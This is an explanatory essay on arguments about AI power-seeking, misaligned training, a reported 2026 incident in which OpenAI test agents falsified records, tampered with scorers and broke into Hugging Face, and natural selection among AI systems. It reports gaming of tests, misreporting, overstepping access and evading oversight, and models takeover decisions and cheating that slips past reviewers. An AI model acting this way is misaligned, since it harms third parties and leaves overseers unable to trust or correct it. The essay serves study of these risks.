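Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also assumes that an AI's desires are random, and uses standard decision theory to work out what it would tend to do. He finds three tendencies:

- It prefers choices that leave less to chance. If it can have A, B or the toss of a coin between them, the coin can never be better than whichever of A and B it likes more.
- It prefers to keep its present desires, as Bostrom thought.
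- It leans towards choices that lead to more choices later, because more of its possible plans begin that way.

Gallow finds no general tendency for an AI to gather resources or improve itself, and concludes that Bostrom's case for catastrophe gets weak support at best. Two of the tendencies he does find can work against each other. In an online reply to a reader, he explained that a future with more choices is also less predictable, and that he had no idea which effect would be stronger in a particular decision. Thorstad notes that disempowering people might reduce an AI's options, because it would have fewer agents to interact with.

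The result depends on what "random desires" means. One critic replied that resources and technology give an agent more control over almost any future outcome, so most desires about the distant future should favour getting them early. Gallow answers that anyone who rejects his way of spreading probability over desires should propose a better one. This demand is fair and applies to both sides. Developers train AI on human writing and useful tasks, a process unlike any random draw of desires.

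Even goal preservation is disputed. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that a rational agent has no need to keep its goals. Suppose the sand-counter drops its goal at noon. Before noon it did what its goal required, and after noon it no longer has that goal, so it never fails to take the means to a goal it has. They may well be right about rationality, but an agent that compares possible futures by how much sand gets counted will still rank the one where it changes its goal near the bottom, and so avoid it. Whether AI systems choose this way depends on how they work, not on the definition of rationality.

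Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom also needs to explain what it means to "promote" a goal. Whether an action promotes a goal can depend on what it is compared with. If seizing a steelworks would start a fight, it might help a paperclip-making AI compared with doing nothing, but hurt it compared with signing a contract for steel. Power is still often useful, as instrumental convergence holds, but how much of it an AI would want depends on its particular goals and the other ways it has to achieve them.

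### Whether training installs the intended goal

If developers could reliably train a system to care about people and accept being switched off, nobody would need to worry about what random goals imply. But researchers describe two ways this training can go wrong.

One way an AI can end up with goals that conflict with ours is by being rewarded for the wrong thing. Russell imagines asking a superintelligence to cure cancer as fast as possible. Within weeks it gives everyone several tumours, because that is the quickest way to test its millions of candidate drugs. In a real but much smaller example, researchers rewarded an agent for leaving as few visibly dry tomatoes as possible, and it learned to put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see any.

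The other is called goal misgeneralisation, where the reward is correct but the system learns a different goal that happened to earn the same reward during training. One agent that learned to open chests with keys also learned to pursue the keys themselves. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI take this reasoning furthest, in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Soares told Persuasion that developers grow AI rather than build it. They understand the training procedure, but not how the finished network produces its behaviour. When a chatbot threatens a journalist, there is no faulty line of code to correct.

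The book compares training with evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who left more descendants, but it made them like sweetness and sex rather than want descendants. Once people had the technology, they invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. People now know what selection favoured, and mostly don't care. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's goals to match its developers' wishes only roughly, and only under conditions like those in training. With enough power, it would satisfy those goals in ways that leave no room for us. Soares thinks the most likely result of building superintelligence is that everyone on the planet dies.

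The comparison is imperfect because developers can, to some extent, examine an AI system's goals, explain what they want from it and correct its behaviour along the way, none of which evolution could do with humans. Thorstad also argues that misgeneralisation becomes less likely as systems become more capable and train on a wider range of situations. The agent that hoarded keys was very simple, and any current language model can explain why hoarding them is a mistake.

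Thorstad tried Russell's example on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. He told it to suppose it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours. It said no, explaining that the point of curing cancer was to save lives and reduce suffering. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a superintelligence would take an instruction absurdly literally, but it is much weaker evidence about what a system would do, because developers train chatbots to give such answers.

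Soares describes users telling a coding system to stop altering the tests that checked its work. The system apologised, then altered the tests again and hid what it had done. It had apparently understood what the users wanted but did something else, much as a person can know what is right without doing it.

The claim that training doesn't reliably install the intended goal therefore still holds. Thorstad accepts that some goals will be wrong and that developers may fail to notice. The further claim that these goals would almost always be fatal to humanity rests largely on the comparison with evolution. Systems with better understanding let developers describe what they want in ordinary language instead of a formula, but developers still have to make the system act on that description.

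### From wanting some power to taking all of it

Thorstad's main objection is about degree. He separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence tend to run together:

1. Power would help agents with many different goals.
2. Many intelligent agents would pursue power.
3. Many intelligent agents would pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently and catastrophically disempowered.

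Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people want a salary, but very few want to rule the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar comparison with states, which seek power but don't destroy every competitor, perhaps because they care at least a little about people elsewhere.

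For an AI to want total power, its goals would have to be wrong in a particular way. Thorstad suggests that it might give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or that it might weigh this harm reasonably but value something else so much that a large enough amount of it would outweigh the harm. An AI that slightly overvalues green tea is also misaligned, but it poses little threat.

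These comparisons offer limited reassurance. Scruples keep Thorstad from robbing banks, but whether AI systems will have scruples is the question at issue. States hold back partly because their rivals can retaliate, and many rulers have taken far more once nobody could stop them. Still, Thorstad is right that the catastrophic claim doesn't follow from the usefulness of power. It needs separate evidence about how much weight AI systems give to people.

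### Whether capable AI has to be an agent

All the arguments so far assume a system that pursues goals over time. The engineer Eric Drexler questioned this assumption in 2019 with a model called Comprehensive AI Services, in which advanced AI is a large collection of services, each with a limited task, such as translating a document, designing a chip or improving another service. Together they could do everything a superintelligence could, including AI research. But a translation service's task ends when it delivers the text, so gaining power for later use would not help it complete that task.

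Drexler's model shows that superhuman ability doesn't logically require a single agent with long-term goals. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* accepts that advanced AI need not be agentic, but notes that there may be pressures toward agency. One is competition, since a company that needs a person to approve each step of a project will be slower than a rival whose AI runs the whole project.

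Companies have moved part of the way towards agents by selling systems that work for hours on one assignment. Turner compares these systems to gig workers, who take a job and work to finish it. Drexler could still count them as services if the assignments are limited. But a limited assignment does not guarantee limited behaviour, as OpenAI found when agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. Capable AI does not have to be an agent, but developers are making agents anyway because they are useful.

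### What has to be added to intelligence

A highly intelligent system will come into conflict with people only if it pursues outcomes over a long enough period for power to be useful, its goals give too little weight to people, and it expects taking power to serve those goals better than cooperating would.

Suppose an AI gets 60 units of what it values if it cooperates with people. If it tries to take over and succeeds, it gets G units, minus a penalty H for the harm to people. If it fails, someone shuts it down and it gets nothing. With a chance of success p, it does better by trying if

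p × (G − H) > 60.

| Gain from a successful takeover (G) | Penalty for harming people (H) | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 60% |
| 100 | 30 | 86% |
| 100 | 50 | Never worth trying |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 0.006% |

An AI that cares moderately about people will never attempt a takeover if its other goals are modest. It has very little to gain from one when it can satisfy a goal almost completely by cooperating, as with finishing a translation. If it cares just as much about people but wants an enormous amount of something else, it will attempt a takeover almost however unlikely it is to succeed, which is Thorstad's second possibility.

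Greater intelligence matters mainly because it makes a takeover more likely to succeed. An AI with the values in the first row would cooperate faithfully if the chance of success were 50% but turn against people once it passed 60%, even though its goals hadn't changed. Good behaviour by a weaker system is therefore limited evidence about a stronger one. The threat of shutdown can lower the 60% threshold. If the same AI expects people to replace it as soon as they discover its goals, cooperating might be worth only 10 units to it instead of 60, and a 10% chance of success would then be enough. Better monitoring would make a takeover less likely to succeed, but could also make the AI more certain that people will discover its goals.

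## What AI systems have done against their developers' wishes

Theory can describe which goals would make a capable AI dangerous, but researchers can only learn what training has produced so far by observing how AI systems behave. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of incidents of AI agents misbehaving, across all the major AI companies.

### How training can teach a system to seek the score

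Suppose a developer trains a coding model on tasks that an automatic test marks 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Nobody has noticed that 30% of the tasks are broken, so no honest program can pass them. On the others, an honest attempt passes 80% of the time, so honest attempts average 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 across all tasks. In 1% of its attempts, the model alters the test instead, which always earns a 1.

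If each round of training multiplies the frequency of each behaviour by its average score and rescales the total to 100%, cheating grows from 1% of attempts to just over half in eight rounds. Real training is messier, and a model may learn to cheat only where honest work fails, but on the broken tasks only cheating earns points.

The developer could give a zero whenever a reviewer catches the model cheating. Cheating then scores less than honest work, on average, once reviewers catch more than 44% of it. But some cheating is harder to spot. If reviewers catch 90% of crude cheating and 20% of subtle cheating, the average scores are 0.1 and 0.8. Crude cheating dies out, while subtle cheating still beats honest work. Penalties can therefore teach models to cheat more cleverly, which is what worries Christiano. Repairing the broken tasks also helps, because it raises the honest average to 0.8.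 Reviewers then need to catch only slightly more than 20% of cheating for honest work to score higher.

A model trained on the faulty tasks might have learned a narrow habit, such as altering tests that look impossible, or a general tendency to get high scores by whatever means work. Its developer couldn't tell which from its behaviour in training, because the difference would appear only in an unfamiliar situation.

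### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each agent received a program with a known security flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to the instructions, any other approach would fail. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into in the required way.

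Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some agents, mostly ones with impossible tasks, discovered that they could leave messages in a shared internal system. In less than a week, about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents went on to attack Hugging Face.

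Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task in the benchmark. They had also read the benchmark paper and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, so they spent most of their effort making their cheating look legitimate. They tried to replace the programs with easier ones, falsify the records of their actions and interfere with the scoring. OpenAI wasn't running any such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

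The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. Agents were looking for records or code there that would show how the scorer worked. Once one agent had found a way in, over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the message board quickly joined. They gained administrator control over parts of the company's internal systems and could change its private source code, though Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Early on 12 July many of the agents stopped running, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

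The investigators had an AI model sort the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning as they joined the attack. An agent could give several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
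| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main reason for about 60% of them, and solutions or other agents' records were the main reason for about 30%, though nobody checked these categories in detail. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to understand the scorer, whereas early reports had described it as an attempt to steal the answers.

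Many of the agents recognised that they were breaking the rules. One wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope", but reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one.

Score-seeking doesn't explain everything in the records. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own result, so that others could learn from them. An agent that sought only its own score would have left those risks to others. Some volunteers believed they had already disqualified themselves and had little to lose. One researcher also pointed out that the agents had sometimes had to collaborate during training, which might explain the rest of the volunteering. Whatever the cause, these agents behaved as if the aim was to get the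 whole group's tasks marked as passed.

### A takeover attempt in miniature, or a test that got out of hand

Christiano thinks the hack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, according to Christiano and Wiblin's introduction to his lectures. Agents with a modest assignment found allies, gained access, falsified records and ended up controlling the computer cluster running their evaluation. Unlike in a takeover, they didn't treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take complete control. But Freedom Bunker's *That’s Terrifying* (2026) quotes Christiano as warning that "future agents may end up treating humans as another obstacle", and would then look for ways around them.

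Others interpreted the behavior much more narrowly. OpenAI said its models had acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem", as Fortune (2026) reported in July. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously while it mapped out what it could do. The later investigation supports much of this. When agents falsified records, they reasoned about fooling the automatic scorer. They very rarely wrote about hiding anything from people.

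Both readings can be right, because the narrow one is about what the agents were trying to achieve and Christiano's is about how they went about it. Access and allies were useful even for passing a test, as instrumental convergence would suggest. The remaining disagreement is over how far these agents were from treating people as opponents.

There is a little evidence of how the agents reacted when people got in their way. When Hugging Face revoked the stolen credentials on 13 July, one agent considered obtaining new ones but decided to wait. Another thought the error message meant the service was overloaded, and also waited. Neither tried to fight back. But all the main coordinators of the attack that the investigators identified had stopped running the day before, so the agents most likely to resist never had to decide whether to do so.

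The agents' narrow goal also offers limited reassurance. They broke into a company to get a test result, although many of them had noted that they had no permission. If a system gives so little weight to other people's property when the stakes are this low, its developers can't assume that it would show more respect when pursuing a larger goal.

### Whether misbehaviour grows with ability

Some growth in these incidents is unavoidable as models become more capable, since a model that can't hack can't break into a company. Whether more capable models are also more willing to cause such incidents is harder to tell. Suppose two models each attempt a forbidden attack in 40% of runs. If the weaker one succeeds in 10% of its attempts and the stronger one in 60%, they complete attacks in 4% and 24% of runs. Counting only completed attacks makes the stronger model look six times as badly behaved,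 even though both are equally willing to attack.

The Hugging Face records offer a comparison between two models. An internal research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, for about 5%. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the two as comparable in scale, so size is unlikely to be the explanation. Several other things could be:

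- **Numbers launched.** If 95% of all the agents in the test ran on the internal model, the two models were equally likely to take part.
- **Training.** OpenAI calls the internal model "highly persistent". Persistence is valuable in an agent that has a hard task, but an agent with an impossible one may persist until it finds something it shouldn't do.
- **Time.** Some agents had budgets large enough to run for days. They had far more opportunity to find the message board than agents that finished quickly.
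- **Safeguards.** For the test, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking by GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and colleagues think these would probably have stopped many of the actions. The results are therefore a poor guide to what customers would see, though a better one to what the model does when nothing stops it.

Most of the 700 attackers joined after seeing that others had, so statistically their attacks were closer to one event than to hundreds of independent ones.

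According to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, Christiano has also cited a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude tried to insert malicious code into an open-source software package. This is good evidence that the problem isn't confined to OpenAI, but it can't show which company's models are worse, because the tasks and incentives were different.

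A rising number of incidents also doesn't prove that models are getting worse. OpenAI's agents worked far more hours in August than in spring, so incidents could have tripled even if the risk per hour of work stayed the same. To find out, researchers would have to give older and newer models the same time, safeguards and tasks, including the same share of impossible tasks, and count attempts separately from successes.

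In the familiar kind of cheating, a single agent alters a test or opens a file of answers. In July, hundreds of agents divided up the work, passed on their notes when they ran out of time and kept projects going for days. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached several milestones that one agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, however long it ran. The harm that agents can do may therefore grow with their number, even if each is no more capable or willing than before.

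### Restraint, and what developers can fix

Training had also given the agents some scruples. One called the attack malicious and didn't take part. Another had gained the ability to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but didn't use it, on ethical grounds, though it kept exploring. A third proposed on the message board that it email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It dropped the plan after another agent vetoed it as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get past security. Wijk and colleagues found that concerns like these rarely changed what agents did, but developers can evidently instil limits that sometimes hold even during a hack.

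The danger from present models is also fairly low according to official assessments, such as the low risk rating for Anthropic's models that METR endorsed. A low rating is compatible with the behaviour at OpenAI, because a model can be untrustworthy and still too weak to cause a catastrophe. Christiano himself told BetaKit and other media that the incidents so far had done "very small-scale harms". But a rating applies only to the models it covers, and companies replace their models every few months.

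Much of what went wrong in July was ordinary carelessness. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. In late June, some of them gained administrator access to the shared system that later carried the messages. After an outage in early July, OpenAI erased the system's contents and restarted the tests, and within two days the agents were communicating again. Better isolation and fewer impossible tasks would make a repeat less likely, but isolation wouldn't change what agents would do if they got out.

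Monitoring agents' written reasoning could help with that. The agents in July went to great lengths to falsify records of their actions, but they made no apparent effort to disguise their reasoning, and many described their plans openly in it. A monitor that read this reasoning in time could have raised the alarm.

The investigation also exposed the weakness of this approach. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts to review, most of them very long, so they had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack. One agent had submitted malicious code under an innocent description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that Sol was covering for the other agent, but doubted they would have noticed if it had been. According to Antena 3, Christiano said in Toronto that neither reading models'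 reasoning nor having weaker models supervise stronger ones has yet been shown to work.

### What this implies for much more capable systems

The July incident is strong evidence that an AI can seek access, allies or concealment even if nobody built it to. OpenAI had asked for none of these and had forbidden some. One case is enough to show that this can happen, but we can't infer from it how often more capable systems would behave this way, or how far they would go.

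More ability might have prevented the attack. The agents went to Hugging Face because they were wrong about the scorer. A system with better information would have submitted the answer without attacking the company, since nobody was checking. It would have cheated just as much, but OpenAI might never have found out. If stronger models cause fewer visible incidents, they may be more trustworthy or just better at cheating without being detected.

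Gary Marcus expects AI to worsen serious dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons but sees no credible way for it to wipe out humanity in the near term. Nothing that happened in July contradicts him. Christiano warns that similar behaviour could do irreversible harm if it appeared in very powerful systems trained on a broader range of tasks. Whether it would appear in them depends largely on what caused it.

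OpenAI's agreement with the investigators excluded that question, along with whether the incident was part of a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators also couldn't run the internal model, so they couldn't see how it behaves when its task is possible. In July, METR called on AI companies to log incidents like this one and investigate the most serious, ideally through independent researchers, to find out what motives lay behind them and how training had produced those motives.

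## Natural selection among AI systems

Harmful AI could become common even if most developers never intend to build it. If people copy and build on systems with a harmful trait more often than systems without it, the trait will spread, as drug resistance spreads among bacteria. Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will push AI toward such traits. His critics expect people to shape AI much as they shaped dogs, by choosing which systems reproduce.

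### Which AI systems can evolve

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin described three conditions that together are enough for evolution by natural selection:

1. **Variation:** individuals differ in their traits.
2. **Inheritance:** new individuals resemble the ones they came from.
3. **Differences in fitness:** some variants leave more successors than others.

For a trait to evolve, it must also help cause the difference in fitness. If an AI company collapses because an accountant stole its money, its models disappear, but not because of their traits.

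None of the conditions requires genes or living things. Hendrycks gives web browsers as an example. Users moved from Internet Explorer to Chrome, and Microsoft later built a browser on the same technology.

Whether AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection depends on what counts as an individual. It could be a running copy of a model, the model as a whole, a fine-tuned version (an existing model that has been trained further) or the company that develops the models.

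| Individual | Variation | Inheritance | Differences in fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running copies of one model | Very little, apart from their instructions and notes | Exact | Some run for longer, but rarely because of a trait of their own |
| Successive models from one company | In ability, style and safety training | Partial, because developers reuse code, data and methods | Developers build on models that perform well and sell |
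| Fine-tuned versions | Each has extra training for its own purpose | Strong, because training starts from the parent's numbers | People download and adapt some far more than others |
| Companies | In strategy and caution | Loose, because staff move and rivals imitate | Some attract customers and investors, and others close |

Natural selection applies best to fine-tuned versions of AI systems. Identical copies hardly evolve, because they have no differences for selection to act on. Selection among companies also matters, because if a cautious company fails, its cautious training methods may disappear too.

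*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) compares the training of a single model to the development of one organism, and the choices of developers, customers and regulators to natural selection. A trait could therefore appear by accident in training and then spread because customers like its effects.

### How Hendrycks expects selfish traits to spread

Hendrycks starts with competition between companies. Suppose a firm's AI has written successful advertisements for a year from detailed instructions. The firm can save time by asking for a new campaign without giving details, and after months without a mistake it stops checking the results. Later it lets the AI spend money and hire staff. A rival that checks everything is slower and more expensive, so it either loses business or gives its AI the same freedom, even if nobody wants to give up control.

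Competition affects which AI agents firms keep. Suppose one firm tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The two agents behave identically most of the time, but the second can break the law when doing so would be profitable and go unnoticed. On average it earns more, so other firms copy it. An agent that only seems useful can do as well as one that is, provided its owner can't tell the difference. Firms are also more likely to get rid of an agent that is easy to switch off than one that has become essential to billing and payroll, regardless of which works better.

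As AI systems gain influence, they help design their successors. Generations get shorter, and the original developers' intentions matter less. Hendrycks concludes that even if some developers build AIs that put people first, less scrupulous AIs will outcompete them. He thinks the pressure will be strongest if there are many different AIs, if they change quickly, and if their developers compete fiercely.

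His historical evidence is about transparency. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero taught itself chess and played much better, but its reasoning was harder to follow. Large language models then turned out to have abilities that nobody had planned. At each step, developers gave up some understanding for better performance. This shows that competition can lead developers to sacrifice a safety property, but a system that is hard to understand does not necessarily work against us.

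### What he means by "selfish"

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps a system's own information to spread, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. An AI that automates a job and leaves someone unemployed is often behaving selfishly in this sense, even if it has no idea what a human is. He also calls an AI selfish if it helps other AIs but not people, because it is helping systems that resemble it. Similarly, when a worker bee dies stinging an intruder, its sacrifice for the hive helps to spread the genes it shares with its relatives.

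This definition makes it easy to show that selection favours selfishness, but it also makes the result less alarming, because a spreadsheet program that puts bookkeepers out of work is selfish in the same sense. The danger comes from narrower traits, such as deceiving people or resisting control, and Hendrycks needs a separate argument that selection favours those. He argues that they are often advantageous, but accepts that an agent that hoards power for itself may do worse than one that shares it with its successors, and that an AI obsessed with paperclips would fare badly against rivals without the obsession.

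Natural selection has also produced altruism, and Hendrycks considers whether the same mechanisms would make AI systems help people. One is kin selection. A gene for helping relatives can spread if

r × b > c,

where c is the cost to the helper and b is the benefit to the relative, both counted in offspring, and r is how closely the two are related. For full siblings r is one half, so the gene spreads if the sibling gains more than two offspring for each one the helper loses. (Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round, but his conclusion doesn't depend on it.) Between a person and an AI, r is close to zero. Between two copies of the same model it is 1, so kin selection would favour AIs that help each other rather than us.

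Another mechanism is reciprocity, in which animals help those that may later return the favour or that have a reputation for helping. Hendrycks thinks this would stop working once AI was far more capable than people, because we would have little to offer in return, which is also why people rarely cooperate with ravens. Group selection, in which groups of cooperators outcompete groups of cheats, would also fail to protect us if AI-only teams did better than teams of AIs and people.

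He is more hopeful about training incentives, an artificial conscience that blocks immoral actions, and alliances of AIs that restrain any member trying to dominate the rest. But his argument against reciprocity applies only to AI that no longer needs people. At present every AI runs on chips that people own and power, so people have a lot to bargain with. Also, most dogs are friendly to people largely because people chose which ones could breed, not because of kin selection, reciprocity or group selection.

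### How quickly a trait spreads, and how screening can stop it

Suppose 1% of AI systems have a certain trait, and in each round people make 5% more copies of them than of other systems. The ratio of systems with the trait to systems without it starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.05 each round. It reaches 1 to 1 after

ln 99 / ln 1.05 ≈ 94 rounds.

If people also screen the systems each round and remove 8% of those with the trait, the growth factor becomes 1.05 × 0.92 = 0.966, and the trait dies out.

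| Share of carriers removed each round | Share with the trait after 50 rounds | After 94 rounds | After 188 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 50% | 99% |
| 3% | 2.5% | 5.4% | 24% |
| 8% | 0.2% | 0.04% | 0.002% |

Screening breaks even when it removes just under 4.8% of the carriers in each round, so it can miss 95% of them and still reduce their share. But it has to remove carriers at a higher rate than harmless systems. If people also remove 3% of harmless systems by mistake, they need to remove over 7.6% of the carriers.

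Screening, like penalties for cheating in training, works less well against a version that is harder to detect. If people remove only 2% of the systems with this harder-to-detect version, it grows by a factor of 1.029 each round and spreads from one system in a thousand to half of them in about 240 rounds. Hendrycks raises a similar worry, pointing out that human societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it, partly because aggressive people behave well when someone is watching.

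Developers have another way to fight a trait, because they can change a system's successors directly. The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the general mathematical description of evolution, has a term for each effect:

change in average trait = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄.

z is 1 for a system with the trait and 0 for one without, w is the system's number of successors, and w̄ is the average of w. Δz is the average difference in z between a system and its successors. The first term measures selection, and the second measures changes between generations. In the first round of the example without screening, selection raises the trait's share by about 0.05 percentage points. If developers retrain the successors and remove the trait from 6% of those that would have inherited it, the second term is about −0.06 points, so the trait's share falls even though people still prefer to copy systems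 that have it. AI developers can make such changes by retraining the model they have, whereas traditional dog breeders had to wait for a suitable puppy.

The length of a round matters as much as the size of the advantage. Ninety-four rounds take 31 years if each round is a new model released every four months, but only about three months if agents copy themselves once a day. A 5% advantage is therefore a minor problem that builds slowly while companies control the copying, but it could become a serious one if they lost control.

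### Domestication or wild evolution

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI may meet Lewontin's conditions, but object that dog breeding meets them too. They argue that Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, where nobody is choosing. Blind selection tends to produce selfish animals, but breeders wanted obedient dogs and often killed any that attacked people, so aggression was a disadvantage for many breeds.

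On one view, something is domesticated to the extent that people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated because most of them choose their own mates. By this test, AI systems are clearly domesticated, since people decide which models to develop and release. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself and competing with other models in the wild.

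AI development also differs from ordinary evolution because companies borrow ideas from each other, so lines of descent mix, and engineers often make large, planned changes instead of small random ones. Boudry and Friederich think these differences weaken the comparison with nature. The differences make it harder for selection to build a complicated instinct gradually, but borrowing can also spread a bad training method through a whole industry in one generation of models.

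Domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe. People have bred fighting dogs, and an army might select the AI that is best at killing. Safety depends on what the breeders want, but Hendrycks argues that companies under competition have to select whatever traits keep them in business. On his view, nearly all industrial AI development is therefore already natural selection. A careful company can't stop others from building less careful systems, and once people depend on an agent, it may be too late to replace it.

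Boudry and Friederich reply that competition can also make technology safer. Airlines compete on their safety records, and nuclear power has become one of the safest sources of energy. Hendrycks also notes that deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95% in two decades, and he wants governments to regulate AI in a similar way. Both sides therefore agree that markets can reward safety, but disagree about whether the AI market will.

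Airline passengers care about safety because they are on the plane, whereas a firm that uses a law-breaking AI agent keeps the profit while other people may suffer the harm. Suppose the agent earns the firm an extra $10,000 a year and regulators have a 5% chance of catching it. The fine would have to exceed $200,000 to make a law-abiding agent the better choice for the firm. Liability laws could achieve this, but only if legislators pass them and someone detects the offences.

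Boudry and Friederich admit that AI would be harder to regulate than nuclear reactors, because it has so many uses and engineers don't fully understand how it works. They answer that farmers bred plants for thousands of years without understanding genetics, though some of the potatoes they bred were poisonous.

They also doubt that AI systems would evolve to deceive their breeders. A system would already have to be selfish to hide its selfishness, so they think the argument is close to circular. The deception would also have to build up over many generations without anyone noticing and selecting against it. But a system can learn to hide things for other reasons, and if ordinary training can produce concealment, selection only has to spread it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, falsified records to satisfy what they thought was an automatic scorer, with no sign that they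 cared about their own survival.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson objects to evolutionary comparisons for a different reason. In *Engineering and Responsibility* (2025), she says that people have a kind of responsibility for what they engineer that they don't have for true evolution. Her objection doesn't make the mathematics of selection wrong, but it is a useful reminder that when a dangerous product succeeds, people have decided to build and buy it.

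### Evolvable AI

Biologists joined the argument in April 2026, when Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published *Evolvable AI* in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They warn that current trends may soon produce AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. They distinguish a "breeder" scenario, where people set the standard of success and control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, where selection comes from an open environment.

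The ecosystem scenario worries them more because even simple digital organisms have evolved to exploit others. In Tierra, a simulation from the early 1990s, short programs competed for memory and processor time. Some soon evolved into parasites, which had lost the code for copying themselves and used their neighbours' code instead. Nobody had designed them to do this, and they were too simple to intend it.

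Szathmáry is known for his work on major evolutionary transitions, such as the appearance of multicellular animals. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes these transitions as changes in the units of evolution. Szathmáry fears that evolving AI could bring about another. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species*, he and his colleagues want humans to keep absolute, centralised control over AI reproduction, because evolution would exploit any weakness in partial measures. The copying example only partly supports their view. Imperfect screening easily defeats a trait with a small, fixed advantage, but it may fail once there is a version of the trait that is hidden from it.

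In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry accepts the distinction between breeder and ecosystem, and says it is much the same as his own between domesticated and feral. Developers already use cycles of variation and selection, for example to improve the instructions they give to models. But people set the tests and decide which versions to keep, so Boudry counts this as domestication.

In a later exchange in the same journal, the two sides agreed that uncontrolled AI evolution would be very dangerous, but disagreed about how close it is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, appeal to the precautionary principle, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that the principle neglects the benefits people give up when they reject a technology,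 such as the lives nuclear power could have saved by replacing coal. But he supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents.

Boudry thinks natural selection might eventually give AI drives of its own, but only after millions of rounds. A complicated new instinct may take that long, but a behaviour that models have already picked up from human writing, such as lying, could spread in under a hundred rounds.

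He also takes some comfort from biology, where parasites almost never wipe out their hosts. But parasites usually need their hosts, so the comparison holds only as long as AI systems need people.

To enforce a ban, regulators would have to know what to look for. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, ask for measurable thresholds that show when an AI system has become evolvable enough to need special controls. One possible threshold, borrowed from epidemiology, is an average of one lasting copy made by each unauthorised copy before someone removes it. If the average is 0.9, an outbreak that starts with one copy dies out after about ten in total, but if it is 1.1, one copy becomes more than a hundred after fifty rounds of copying. This threshold would measure whether AI can spread without permission, and regulators would need another to tell whether it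 is also changing as it spreads.

AI that designs its own successors blurs the distinction between breeding and wild evolution. Boudry and Friederich argue that such AI would plan its own evolution, so selection still wouldn't be blind. But the AI's foresight would help us only if its goals matched ours. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) adapts the mathematics of biological evolution to this case. It assumes that, at least at first, people will decide which AI systems get computing power and therefore which lines of descent grow. On that assumption, people could remain the breeders after AI took over the design work, as long as they controlled the chips and could tell a good successor from a bad one.

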